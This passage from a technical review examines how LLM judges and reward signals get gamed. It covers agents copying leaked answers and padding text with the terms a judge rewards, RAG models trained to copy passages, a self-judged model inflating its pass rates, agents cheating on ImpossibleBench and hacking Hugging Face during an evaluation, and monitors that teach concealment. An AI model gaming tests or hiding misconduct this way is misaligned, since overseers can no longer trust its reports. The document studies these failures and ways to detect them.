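| Scope misclassification | 17 | 17 | 6 (35.3%) |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 17 | 12 (70.6%) |
| Policy placement | 9 | 9 | 8 (88.9%) |

Some of the clean figures, which Wahi treats as true capability, may be too low, because losing the file tools can also hurt an honest agent. In one baseline without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt opened with an emphatic order to read a reference file. Wahi's loop added an instruction to skip the file when no tools were available. The instruction fixed two of the four cases when it was placed below the original order, and a version placed at the top and marked as taking priority fixed all four.

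Agents that tamper with an evaluation are not always trying to get the answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and found in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked.

### Six rounds of judge repair

Wahi could measure how generous a judge was only in the code suite, where both the judge and the experts gave numerical scores. One service allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, which eventually crashes the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and the expert gave it 1. Another program contained production passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and described the error handling as a strength, calling it defensive. Because the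 judge had read the relevant lines and misjudged a serious fault, an instruction to look more carefully was unlikely to help.

Judges in the contract suites could also put trivial errors ahead of serious ones. One clause contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, along with a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

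Wahi tried to make the code judge less generous by revising its prompt. The table shows how often the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores, and its average error in points, for each round.

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
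| 4 | Added verification steps | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and changed only the output order, so that the judge had to write its rationale before its score. A language model generates text sequentially, so if it writes the score first, it can only use the rationale to justify a score it has already chosen.

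In a single run, the new order produced five more exact matches than round 5, but only three more than the original rubric. Average error also fell, which makes a real improvement more likely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran a related test, comparing judges that gave a rationale before the verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. Without the rationale, judges generally did worse on easier comparisons. On harder ones, weaker models often did much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. The benefit of writing the rationale first may therefore depend on the model.

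The reference scores limit what anyone can conclude from these rounds. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. For the other 39, Wahi used scores from a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, so the table mostly measures how well one model agrees with another.

The drop in agreement that Wahi attributes to overfitting could also come from errors in the labeling model's scores. The prompt that reached 51.9% on the full suite had reached 80% on the 15 directories used for tuning, which appear to be the same 15 that the engineers scored. If so, the judge matched the engineers on 12 of 15 directories and the labeling model on about 16 of the other 39.

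Wahi concludes that a judge can misread or ignore a rubric but has to follow the order set for its output. That may be why the sixth round worked, but the failure of the other rounds doesn't show that rewriting a rubric is useless. In experiments by Kleinkop and colleagues, all twelve update methods, including those that only rewrote the rubric, ended with lower typical errors than a judge that never changed. Rewriting the rubric as soon as recent errors passed a threshold gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for rewriting it on a fixed schedule.

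Rewriting may have worked there because those judges had a human score for every item. It may also have helped that they checked shop conversations for bias, toxicity and unsuitable personalization, which are mostly visible in the text. Spotting a memory leak, by contrast, requires predicting what the code will do when it runs.

Wahi has also designed, but not tested, a judge with four roles. One lists the facts, one argues for a high score, one argues against it, and the last decides. If the side arguing against a high score proves a serious defect, the score can't exceed a fixed limit, however persuasive the other side is.

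### Checks that outrank the judge

Wahi's remedy keeps the LLM judge but takes away its final say. Before the Teacher sees an edit, ordinary code rejects it if it does any of the following:

- adds more than one worked example to the prompt;
- changes more than two instructions, or more than five if the Critic has called for a restructuring;
- tells the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services;
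- leaves the prompt unreadable to the program that loads it, or changes the task or the required output format.

The Teacher cannot override a mechanical rejection. In Wahi's notation, M(p) equals 1 when an edit p passes the mechanical checks, and T(p) equals 1 when the Teacher approves it. The Orchestrator applies p to the current prompt S only if both equal 1. It then keeps the edit only if R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S), where R is the pass rate on the training cases and S ⊕ p is the edited prompt.

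Examples are limited because copying a test case into the prompt is the easiest way to memorize it. Any example must use invented names and state the general principle behind it, and the Teacher looks for runs of about ten or more words copied from a test case. A rule can also be overfitted to the test cases. For instance, a maximum contract term taken from a professional standard will hold for new contracts, but one the Optimizer inferred from three test cases that happened to fail may not. The two rules could have the same wording, so no check on the text can separate them, and Wahi leaves that decision to the Teacher.

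The order of the checks also saves money, because the mechanical checks cost almost nothing and the system can discard a broken edit before running the more expensive ones. In the one run with full records, diagnosing, drafting and grading an edit took about 15,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), while running the suite of 100 cases took about 45 million.

These rules are good at stopping edits that break the system or help an agent cheat, but much weaker against edits that match the judge's preferences. The preamble full of preferred terms could fit within the limits, since it needs no examples, tools or change of format. The comparison R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S) is mechanical, but the pass rates it compares come partly from the LLM judge, and the preamble raises them. A short edit that deletes the tax rules could get through the same way, because the wrong label rewards it. In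 both cases, only the Teacher could still stop the edit. Wahi lists the judge's rigid demand for certain phrases and its confusion about severity as problems without a mechanical solution.

Wahi similarly argues in the later paper on reward hacking that failing a format check proves the format is wrong, but passing it is little evidence that the content is right.

Held-out cases provide another check. The Orchestrator splits a suite once, at the start. The models that propose and grade edits have no access to the held-out cases, and the Orchestrator receives only the overall pass rate on them. In the largest suite, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the study that supports a claim of general improvement. But the 10.5-point gain is two cases out of 19, and a rerun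 with no changes can shift the result by one case.

Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set. This includes all seven compliance suites, including those exposed to the vocabulary trick. A held-out set might not have caught the trick. According to the later paper, new cases can reveal that a prompt has memorized old ones, but a shortcut that works on every case will also work on the new ones if the same judge scores them.

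### Cases that no honest agent can pass

Wahi discovered the copied answers through a mistake in a test case. The reference answer for one contract required the agent to report an ordinary period in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No sensible analysis would produce that answer, but the agents with perfect scores had produced it.

PROCTOR now plants one such case in each suite. Wahi calls them canaries, after the fake credentials that security teams leave in a system to reveal intruders. With one canary among 47 cases, an honest agent can pass at most 46, so a perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result. The test works without knowing how an agent got the answer, so it can help catch leaks that nobody has thought of.

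In the later paper, Wahi treats a pass on a canary as an alarm rather than proof of cheating, since coincidence, an ambiguous case or an unrelated bug can also cause one. He also recommends reporting canaries separately from the quality score, so that deliberately wrong answers don't become part of what the system is optimized for.

The deleted tax rules show why this separation also matters inside the loop. An optimizer treats a canary like any other failed case. If the Critic receives it among the failures, the Optimizer might add a rule about reporting periods. The agent would then pass the canary without any leak, and its prompt would be worse.

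*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes canaries that are harder to trigger by chance. They are random values hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. An agent that repeats one has reached a part of the system that should have been off limits, so its score is not trustworthy. An agent could conceivably complain about punctuation by chance, but it is very unlikely to guess a random value.

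In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking them. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming problems.

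The cheating rate also depended on what else an agent could do. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate on another set of project tasks fell from 54% to 9%. An agent that fails a single canary may therefore still cheat in a different setup. Impossible cases also need testing before use. In one set of project tasks, the researchers discarded 8.8% of the altered tests because they could still be passed with the original solution or with no solution at all.

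Canaries are mainly useful for detecting leaked answers. An agent that fills its explanations with terms the judge rewards would still fail the canary, which flags only agents that pass it.

### What the gates rejected and what they missed

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi's gates rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three told the agent to read files or run commands, and two contained too many examples. The other two were the placeholder rubric and a canary that an agent had passed by using stored answers.

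Wahi describes all 13 as harmful promotions that the gates prevented, but the total is too high. Elsewhere, the study reports that the gate promoted the prompt in the placeholder rubric incident and that a human audit caught it. The two rejections for too many examples came from inconsistent rules, since the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per edit and the gate allowed only one. The study also did not run a comparison without the gates, so the overall damage they prevented is unknown. In the detailed run on 100 cases, the gates rejected nothing.

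The Teacher approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, which is the clearest evidence against relying on it. It reads the text of an edit, which the Optimizer writes to get it approved, but has no information about how the agent will behave afterwards. Only running the agent again revealed the harm. The mechanical checks recognize only the patterns somebody wrote down, so an edit that tells an agent to look for files can pass if its wording is unfamiliar.

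Retries increase the optimization pressure on the Teacher. Within an iteration, the Optimizer retains the objections to its earlier drafts, which help it fix real faults but also reveal what this particular Teacher will accept. Zhong and colleagues found both effects in programming agents when they allowed several submissions with feedback. The average pass rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

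Wahi limits the Optimizer to three attempts partly for this reason. An edit that the Teacher accepts on the third attempt may be better than the first draft, or it may only be better suited to the Teacher. Comparing first-attempt and third-attempt edits on cases and with a judge that neither model has seen would help distinguish these possibilities, but Wahi does not report such a comparison.

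## Answer generators trained toward what a judge rewards

Training a model's weights can shift its answers toward what an evaluator prefers, much as prompt editing led the contract-review agents to use a judge's vocabulary. Several experiments in 2026 examined this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers using passages that software retrieves from a collection of documents.

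### Scoring an answer without knowing the right one

A reference-free judge scores an answer without a correct one to compare it with. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known set of such scores. To measure faithfulness, a language model splits the answer into short statements and decides whether the retrieved passages support each one. The score is F = |V|/|S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number supported. To measure relevance, the model writes questions that the answer would fit, and software calculates how closely they resemble the original question.

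Neither score depends on whether the answer is right. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which uses Ragas in a system that screens for breaches of environmental law, notes that a report can count as faithful even if it cites a condition the search retrieved by mistake.

Copying is an easy way to be faithful in this sense, since a passage nearly always supports a sentence taken from it. In a test on 50 Wikipedia pages, the Ragas faithfulness score agreed with human annotators in 95% of comparisons. Each comparison paired an answer based on the page with one ChatGPT wrote without it. The test showed that the score can detect answers that ignore the source, but it included no answers that copied the source without addressing the question.

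### Training on cheap substitutes for the judge

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained RAG models toward the qualities that reference-free judges score. The reward came from lexical proxies, simple formulas based on the words in a text, rather than from the judge itself, because calling a language model to grade every practice answer is expensive. Among other things, these proxies rewarded overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages.

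The training methods were GRPO and the related GDPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is its reward and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If copying produces more overlap than writing does, the copied answers in each group tend to have positive advantages.

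The models learned to copy, and a reference-free judge would also rate their outputs as highly faithful. Keeping a judge out of training therefore does not protect it from gaming if the training reward has the same weakness. The copying occurred in three model families, on a general-domain benchmark as well as medical questions, and under every tested reward weighting that gave credit for overlap. It also occurred 100% of the time on papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models were not reciting memorized text.

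To measure how this affected true quality, Nagori used PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research with known answers. The audit counted an answer only if the model stated it itself. The original model's accuracy was 0.51, while models trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 0.21. Random guessing among three options would score about 0.33, so many of the trained models' outputs probably contained no stated answer. The models may still have been able to work out the answers, but that doesn't help a user who asks a yes-or-no question and gets a paragraph from a paper.

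Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74. Because the sample is small, a standard 95% interval for the correlation is wide, running from about −0.92 to −0.29. The outputs support a causal link, because accuracy fell where copied text replaced an answer. When a model answered before copying, the copied text added clutter but left the answer intact.

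Some models repeated the question in a tagged part of the output, a form of gaming that did no measurable harm to accuracy. This can raise a relevance score because questions generated from the output will resemble the one it repeats. A developer who treated every sign of gaming as equally urgent could spend time removing the repeated question while the copying continued.

### Repairs that made things worse

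Nagori also tested a penalty for badly formatted output, a common way to discourage gaming. The experiment used a two-by-two design, with the penalty and a procedure called cleaning each on or off. The same six random seeds ran in all four conditions, so differences between seeds could not explain differences between conditions. The penalty increased copying, with a copy rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for cleaning alone.

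The penalty saturates, meaning that it stops growing once the output is bad enough. In GRPO, a penalty that has reached its limit can lose its effect entirely. Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for overlap, and all four get the maximum penalty of 0.5. Their rewards become −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The mean also falls by 0.5, so each answer keeps the same advantage, and training still favors the one with the most overlap. This would explain a penalty that has no effect. For copying to increase, copied text must also avoid the penalty better than the model's own writing does, which is plausible because sentences from published papers are already well formed.

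Caps on penalties also matter in customer support. The final reward in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) multiplies an answer's score by 0.4 + 0.6(1 − v), where v measures how badly the agent broke rules on matters such as privacy and required tool calls. Even the worst violation therefore leaves 40% of the score. With everything else equal, an answer that covers all the required content and breaks every rule still beats a rule-abiding answer that covers less than about 14% of it. The reward's length penalty has no such floor. Beyond 5,000 tokens, it multiplies the score by (5,000/T)², where T is the number of tokens generated, so an agent that uses 10,000 tokens keeps a quarter of its score.

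Penalizing copying directly seems like the obvious solution. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, tried it with a reward that came straight from an automated checker, as the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. They write this reward as

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a),

where ρ is the share of sentences the model copies, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences with support. In one dataset, human annotators found 1.9% of copied sentences unsupported and 12.2% of self-written ones. At those rates, a model that switched from writing everything to copying everything would raise its reward from 87.8% to 98.1% without becoming any more reliable as a writer.

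The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on a set of open-ended questions. All figures except answer length are percentages, and the last column measures whether the response contains the expected short answers.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
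| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Every trained model earned a higher reward than the base model and gave fewer of the expected answers. The copy penalty reduced copying, but the model trained with it refused most questions, and two thirds of its sentences were so empty that the checker accepted them from the question alone. This model was the worst of the four by the measure in the last column.

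Some evaluations would have counted those refusals as successes. In tests of agents with long-term memory, *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) found that between 11% and 65% of the responses an LLM judge marked correct were refusals to answer. On one benchmark, correcting for this reversed the ranking of the methods.

Pham and colleagues got better results by changing what earns a reward. Their method rewards a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it, and it helps answer the question. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. However, two LLM judges that compared whole answers rated the results only about as good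 as the base model's, so there is little evidence that readers would prefer the new answers overall.

Developers can look for some of these problems before training anything. *HERALD* (2026) tests a reward as one would test a program. It edits a record of a search agent's work to break a specific rule, then checks whether the reward scores the original or the edited version higher. Rewards with several parts can fail this test even when one part targets the violation. For instance, an agent that skips a search avoids the deduction for using a tool, which can outweigh the penalty for skipping the search.

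### Answers with no score

An average score is also misleading if the judge fails to score many of the answers. Nagori found that Ragas returned no faithfulness score for 28–41% of answers from the models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. A score can be missing because the judge extracts no statements, which makes |S| zero and the formula undefined, or because the scoring program cannot read the judge's output.

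Suppose a team asks two models the same 100 questions. The judge scores 95 of the base model's answers, with an average of 0.80, and 65 of the copying model's answers, with an average of 0.90. A dashboard that ignores missing scores shows the copying model ahead by 0.10. But the copying model's average over all 100 answers could be anywhere from 0.585 to 0.935, depending on whether its 35 unscored answers all deserve 0, all deserve 1, or fall somewhere between. The base model's range is much narrower, from 0.76 to 0.81. If the base model's true average is 0.80, the copying model is ahead only if its unscored answers deserve an average above about 0.61.

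Missing scores are rarely a random sample. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, missing scores clustered in particular judges and metrics and, for one judge, in longer prompts. That judge left out only 1.6% of its scores, but the gaps affected 10.4% of the responses, so dropping every incomplete response would discard far more data than the 1.6% suggests.

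Counting missing scores as zero would remove any advantage from confusing the judge, but it would also give honest answers a zero whenever the judge failed to score them. Comparing the models only on questions where both received a score is fairer, but it leaves out the rest. The simplest precaution is to report the share of answers scored next to every average and have people read a sample of the unscored answers. In this case, the gap in coverage was a warning that the copying models' outputs were unusual.

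### Using the judge as the reward

The results differ when the judge supplies the reward. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B on math problems, with the model as its own judge. In one run, the share of solutions the judge passed rose from 65% to 81% after one iteration, while the share with the correct answer stayed near 24%. The pass rate rose this way with three of five random seeds and fell slightly with the other two.

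The inflated solutions also misled a judge from another model family, which went from accepting 35% of wrong solutions to accepting 62% in the same run. The researchers then changed the reward so that a verifier solved each problem without seeing the model's solution and compared the results afterwards. The verifier's pass rate stayed almost identical to the true accuracy, and it accepted only about 0.5% of wrong solutions, but the model still did not get better at math.

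Training directly on the judge left accuracy flat here, while training on the lexical proxies in Nagori's experiment cut accuracy by more than half. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that training on a substitute is safer than training on the judge. When the evaluator is a misconduct monitor, rewarding a model for passing can teach it to hide its misconduct. Wang and colleagues include concealed intent among the behaviors that can develop from learned shortcuts.

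### How different evaluators shift an agent's strategy

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent whose model stays fixed while it learns to choose among 11 strategies, each of which is a line added to its prompt, such as "Derive from first principles." In each round:

1. The agent picks a strategy at random, in proportion to the strategies' current weights.
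2. It writes one response with that strategy and another with a fixed step-by-step instruction.
3. An evaluator chooses the better response.
4. The strategy gains weight if its response wins and loses weight, by a smaller step, if it loses.

Liu ran this process on eight text tasks and eight visual tasks, most of which described the images in words. To measure how far habits formed on one kind of task carry over to the other, Liu trained the agent on visual tasks from scratch and also after it had adapted to text tasks. The coupling coefficient compares the two results:

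γ = ‖w_T→V − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖.

Here w_V is the list of weights after visual tasks alone, w_T→V is the list after text and then visual tasks, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For example, with two strategies, if visual tasks alone lead to weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and text and then visual tasks lead to 0.8 and 0.2, γ is 0.6. Liu treats values above about 0.5 as substantial.

This measures an evaluator's pull only indirectly. An evaluator that strongly favors the same strategy on every task could push both lists toward the same weights, and γ would be close to zero despite the strong pull.

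Across eight conditions with different evaluators and settings, four had strong coupling, with average γ from 1.06 to 1.18, and the other four had averages from 0.00 to 0.19. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared in both groups. In May 2026 its γ averaged 1.18 over eight runs, but in June the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight. Liu attributes the difference to a silent update of the model.

Eight exact zeros suggest a more ordinary fault. Because the agent picks strategies at random, working verdicts should leave each run with slightly different weights. If the calls to the evaluator had failed, the weights would never have moved, and γ would be exactly zero. Liu reached the model through a third-party service, and excluded another GPT-4o result, with zeros for both concentration and accuracy, as a data artifact. When Liu repeated the experiment on June 27 through a different service, strong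 coupling returned in all ten runs, with averages of 1.25 and 1.01 for two versions of the update rule. A fault in the earlier June batch fits these results at least as well as a model that changed and then changed back. Scoring a frozen set of human-labeled items in each batch would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

The high values are also hard to interpret without a baseline for chance. Liu reports that an evaluator choosing winners at random still concentrates the agent's weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.72 times their mean. Two unrelated lists of weights with that much spread would have a γ of roughly 0.8. If the random baseline came from a comparable procedure, much of the coupling in the strong conditions could come from the agent fitting noise rather than a real preference.

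The preferences the evaluators did have may have been about format. The step-by-step strategy received 48% of the weight in one analysis and produced the longest responses on average. Length and weight had a correlation of 0.89 across six strategies, but across 60 individual responses it was only 0.22 and not statistically significant. Responses written with the same strategy were barely more alike in wording than responses written with different strategies, so the evaluators had little difference in content to judge.

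## Fine-tuned judges facing newer models

When a team moves its agent to a newer model, an unchanged judge can become less reliable. This is a particular concern for fine-tuned judges, which are language models, usually small ones, trained on examples of good and bad judgments. Such a judge can judge as well as a much larger general-purpose model, but its training examples come from the models of a particular period.

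*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, reports how well these judges cope with newer models, older models and new questions.

### Three tests of shelf life

The study used about 40,000 olympiad-style math problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics. All the questions had known answers. Nine language models answered each question 20 times. On the math problems, four older or smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, were right 17–26% of the time, while five newer or larger ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, were right 42–50%.

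In each test item, a judge sees a question with one correct and one incorrect response, both from the same model, so that it can't rely on differences in style between models. The judge gets credit only if it picks the correct response in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

Singh and colleagues trained three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) as judges, with separate versions trained on responses from the older and the newer models. GPT-4o wrote the example judgments. They used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate the correct examples. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of correct and incorrect judgments to make the correct one more likely. The third method combines SFT and DPO.

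In the table, J_old and J_new are judges trained on older and newer responses, and A_old and A_new are a judge's accuracies on older and newer responses. Differences are in percentage points. The ranges cover every combination of model and training method, although the study did not test Llama on MMLU-Pro.

| Test | Calculation | Math | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | A_new(J_old) − A_old(J_old) | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
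| Gain from retraining | A_new(J_new) − A_new(J_old) | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Backward compatibility | A_old(J_new) − A_old(J_old) | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Question generalization | Accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on seen questions | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

Every judge trained on responses from older models did worse on responses from newer ones, by an average of 3.6 points in math. This drop is poor evidence that the judges had become outdated, because the same three models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer responses before any training as judges. The newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

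The gain from retraining is better evidence because it comes from comparing two judges on the same responses. It averaged 4.1 points in math. Eight of the nine retrained math judges also did better on newer responses than on older ones, reversing the pattern in the untrained models.

Retraining on newer responses did little harm to a judge's accuracy on older ones, with an average loss of about one point in math. This matters to teams that still run older agents or want to compare new results with old ones. In Singh and colleagues' math results, the two smaller DPO judges gained less than a point on older responses and the 24-billion-parameter one lost 2.3 points, although they describe DPO judges as consistently improving on such responses.

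New questions caused the largest drops in accuracy. In 17 of the 18 math comparisons, judges were less accurate on unseen questions than on questions that had appeared in their training data with different responses. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets, so the unseen questions were not harder. The judges may have partly memorized which answers were correct. A team that validates a judge on questions from its training data will probably overestimate how well the judge handles new ones.

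In math, judges retrained from scratch on newer responses gained 4.0 to 7.6 points with DPO or the combined method, but at most 2.0 with SFT alone. Singh and colleagues also tried continuing to train existing DPO judges on the newer responses, which takes less compute. The three judges gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 from scratch. Singh and colleagues describe the remaining advantage of starting from scratch as close to zero for two of the judges, but the accuracies they report differ by about four points for all three. The comparison is also uneven, because the continued judges went through the new responses once and the others three times.

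With 2,500 pairs in each test, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about one point, so some of the small effects on MMLU-Pro could be noise. The study also can't separate the effect of newer models from that of stronger ones. Nobody had optimized the newer models against these judges, so the results measure judge staleness without reward hacking.

### Why more of the old data does not help

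*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a judge can become outdated even if its original training data was unlimited. The paper studies reward models, judges whose numerical scores serve as the reward in training.

Let L_π(θ) be the average error of a judge with parameters θ on the outputs of policy π. Let θ₁ be the best parameters for the starting policy π₁, and θᵢ the best for a later policy πᵢ. By definition,

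L_πᵢ(θ₁) ≥ L_πᵢ(θᵢ).

Labeling more outputs from π₁ brings the judge closer to θ₁, but θ₁ may be the wrong target once the policy has changed. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right verdict on each input stays the same.

For example, suppose a judge can only compare the lengths of two answers. Its training data contains two kinds of pairs.

| Kind of pair | Better answer | Share under old policy | Share under new policy |
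|---|---|---|---|
| Only one answer shows its working | Longer | 80% | 20% |
| Both show their working, and one adds padding | Shorter | 20% | 80% |

Under the old policy, the best rule is to choose the longer answer, which is right 80% of the time. Under the new policy, that rule is right only 20% of the time. The judge would still learn it from a million more pairs from the old policy. If the new policy trained against this judge, the judge would encourage the padding by rewarding length.

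The inequality becomes an equality if some available setting of the judge is right about every output. A judge that could recognize both working and padding would not need to rely on length. It would still need training examples that distinguish them, because if the longer answer were better in every training pair, length alone would predict the better answer in all of them.

New human labels would correct the judge, but Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper method that reweights the old ones. Each old pair gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the example, pairs in which only one answer shows its working get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, and pairs with padding get 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the reweighted data, the shorter answer is better 80% of the time, so retraining gives the right rule. The method fails if the old data contains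 no padded answers, and it is unreliable if there are only a few, because those few then carry most of the weight.

The researchers tested the method on summarization, using a larger reward model in place of human judgment. Ordinary training of a 1-billion-parameter model produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With two rounds of judge retraining, the rate rose to 73.6%.

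Reweighting probably explains only part of that gain. To keep the weights from varying too much, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair 1,000 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one counted less than 1% more than a pair equally likely under both. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy's most recent version instead of its original one. In a separate run with one random seed, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reweighting old labels fixes a stale judge, though the argument about covariate shift doesn't depend on this result.

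### Updating the judge with the policy

The most common remedy is to train the judge on the policy's current outputs. Two systems from 2025 do this but get their labels in very different ways.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained small models on math problems with known answers. One cycle goes like this:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem.
2. The judge scores each solution, with the correct answer available for comparison.
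3. The policy trains to make high-scoring solutions more likely.
4. A deterministic program called Math-Verify checks the final answers, and the system picks one solution that passes.
5. A language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new answer is wrong.
6. The judge trains to score the correct solution above the altered one.

Cooper's labels therefore come from outside the loop. Math-Verify often rejects correct answers in unusual formats. In a preliminary test, it accepted only 63% of correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. This high precision suits step 4, which needs only one reliable example per problem.

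The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across five math benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores. (The study gives 38.9 for Qwen with the frozen judge, which doesn't match its five scores.)

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen judge | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

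Training against the frozen judge made both models far worse. With Qwen, accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps while the judge's average score rose close to its maximum of 1. With Cooper, the average score stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. But Math-Verify alone also prevented the collapse, and adding a judge improved on it by only about half a point.

Hong and colleagues also tracked the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a fixed set of labeled solutions. It stayed near 89.7% throughout training, which shows that the updates did not damage the judge, but not that they kept it accurate on the policy's new outputs. The frozen judge scored 89.4%, and would have scored the same during the collapse because it never changed.

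Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, worked on general instructions, which have no answer key. Their cycle has five steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the judge ranks them.
2. The policy trains with DPO to favor high-ranked responses over low-ranked ones.
3. From the saved versions of the new policy, the system keeps the one that beats the old policy most often according to the judge.
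4. The old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the system labels the new policy's answer as the better one.
5. The judge trains on these pairs, along with older pairs that the original judge labeled, and then guides the next round of policy training.

No person or outside model supplies a label. *EvoLM* also relies on the assumption in step 4, that newer responses are better. Shi and colleagues add a filter that discards a pair if the current judge scores the old response much higher than the new one.

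Two policy updates with an updated judge raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general instructions and corrects for answer length. Three rounds of similar training with a fixed judge reached 47.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical requests, the win rate was 38.4% with the updated judge and 34.7% with the fixed one. GPT-4 decided the winners in both tests. The policy's Arena-Hard answers grew 24% longer between its first and second updates, so some of the gain on that test may reflect a bias toward longer answers.

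After two updates, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. The entire net gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose 9.3 points. Accuracy on safety did not change, and small changes in the two chat categories canceled each other out.

When the judge trained only on comparisons between the old and new policies, without the older pairs in step 5, its accuracy fell slightly. When it trained only on the older pairs, it kept its accuracy, but the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.3 points lower than when the judge trained on both. Shi and colleagues suggest that the older pairs keep the judge from forgetting its earlier training, while the comparisons adapt it to the policy's new outputs.

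### Learning to approve the policy's mistakes

Mutual-Taught has the same weakness as *EvoLM*. Once the policy exploits the judge, the system labels the exploits as improvements. For example, a judge that slightly overrates long answers would learn from padded answers to prefer length more strongly, which would encourage more padding in the next round.

The safeguards don't break this cycle, because they rely on the same judge. The judge selects the policy version whose answers it scores highest, and the filter keeps any padded answer that the judge scores highly. Updating the judge makes it more familiar with the policy's current outputs, but can also train it to reward their faults, which would do more harm than leaving it out of date.

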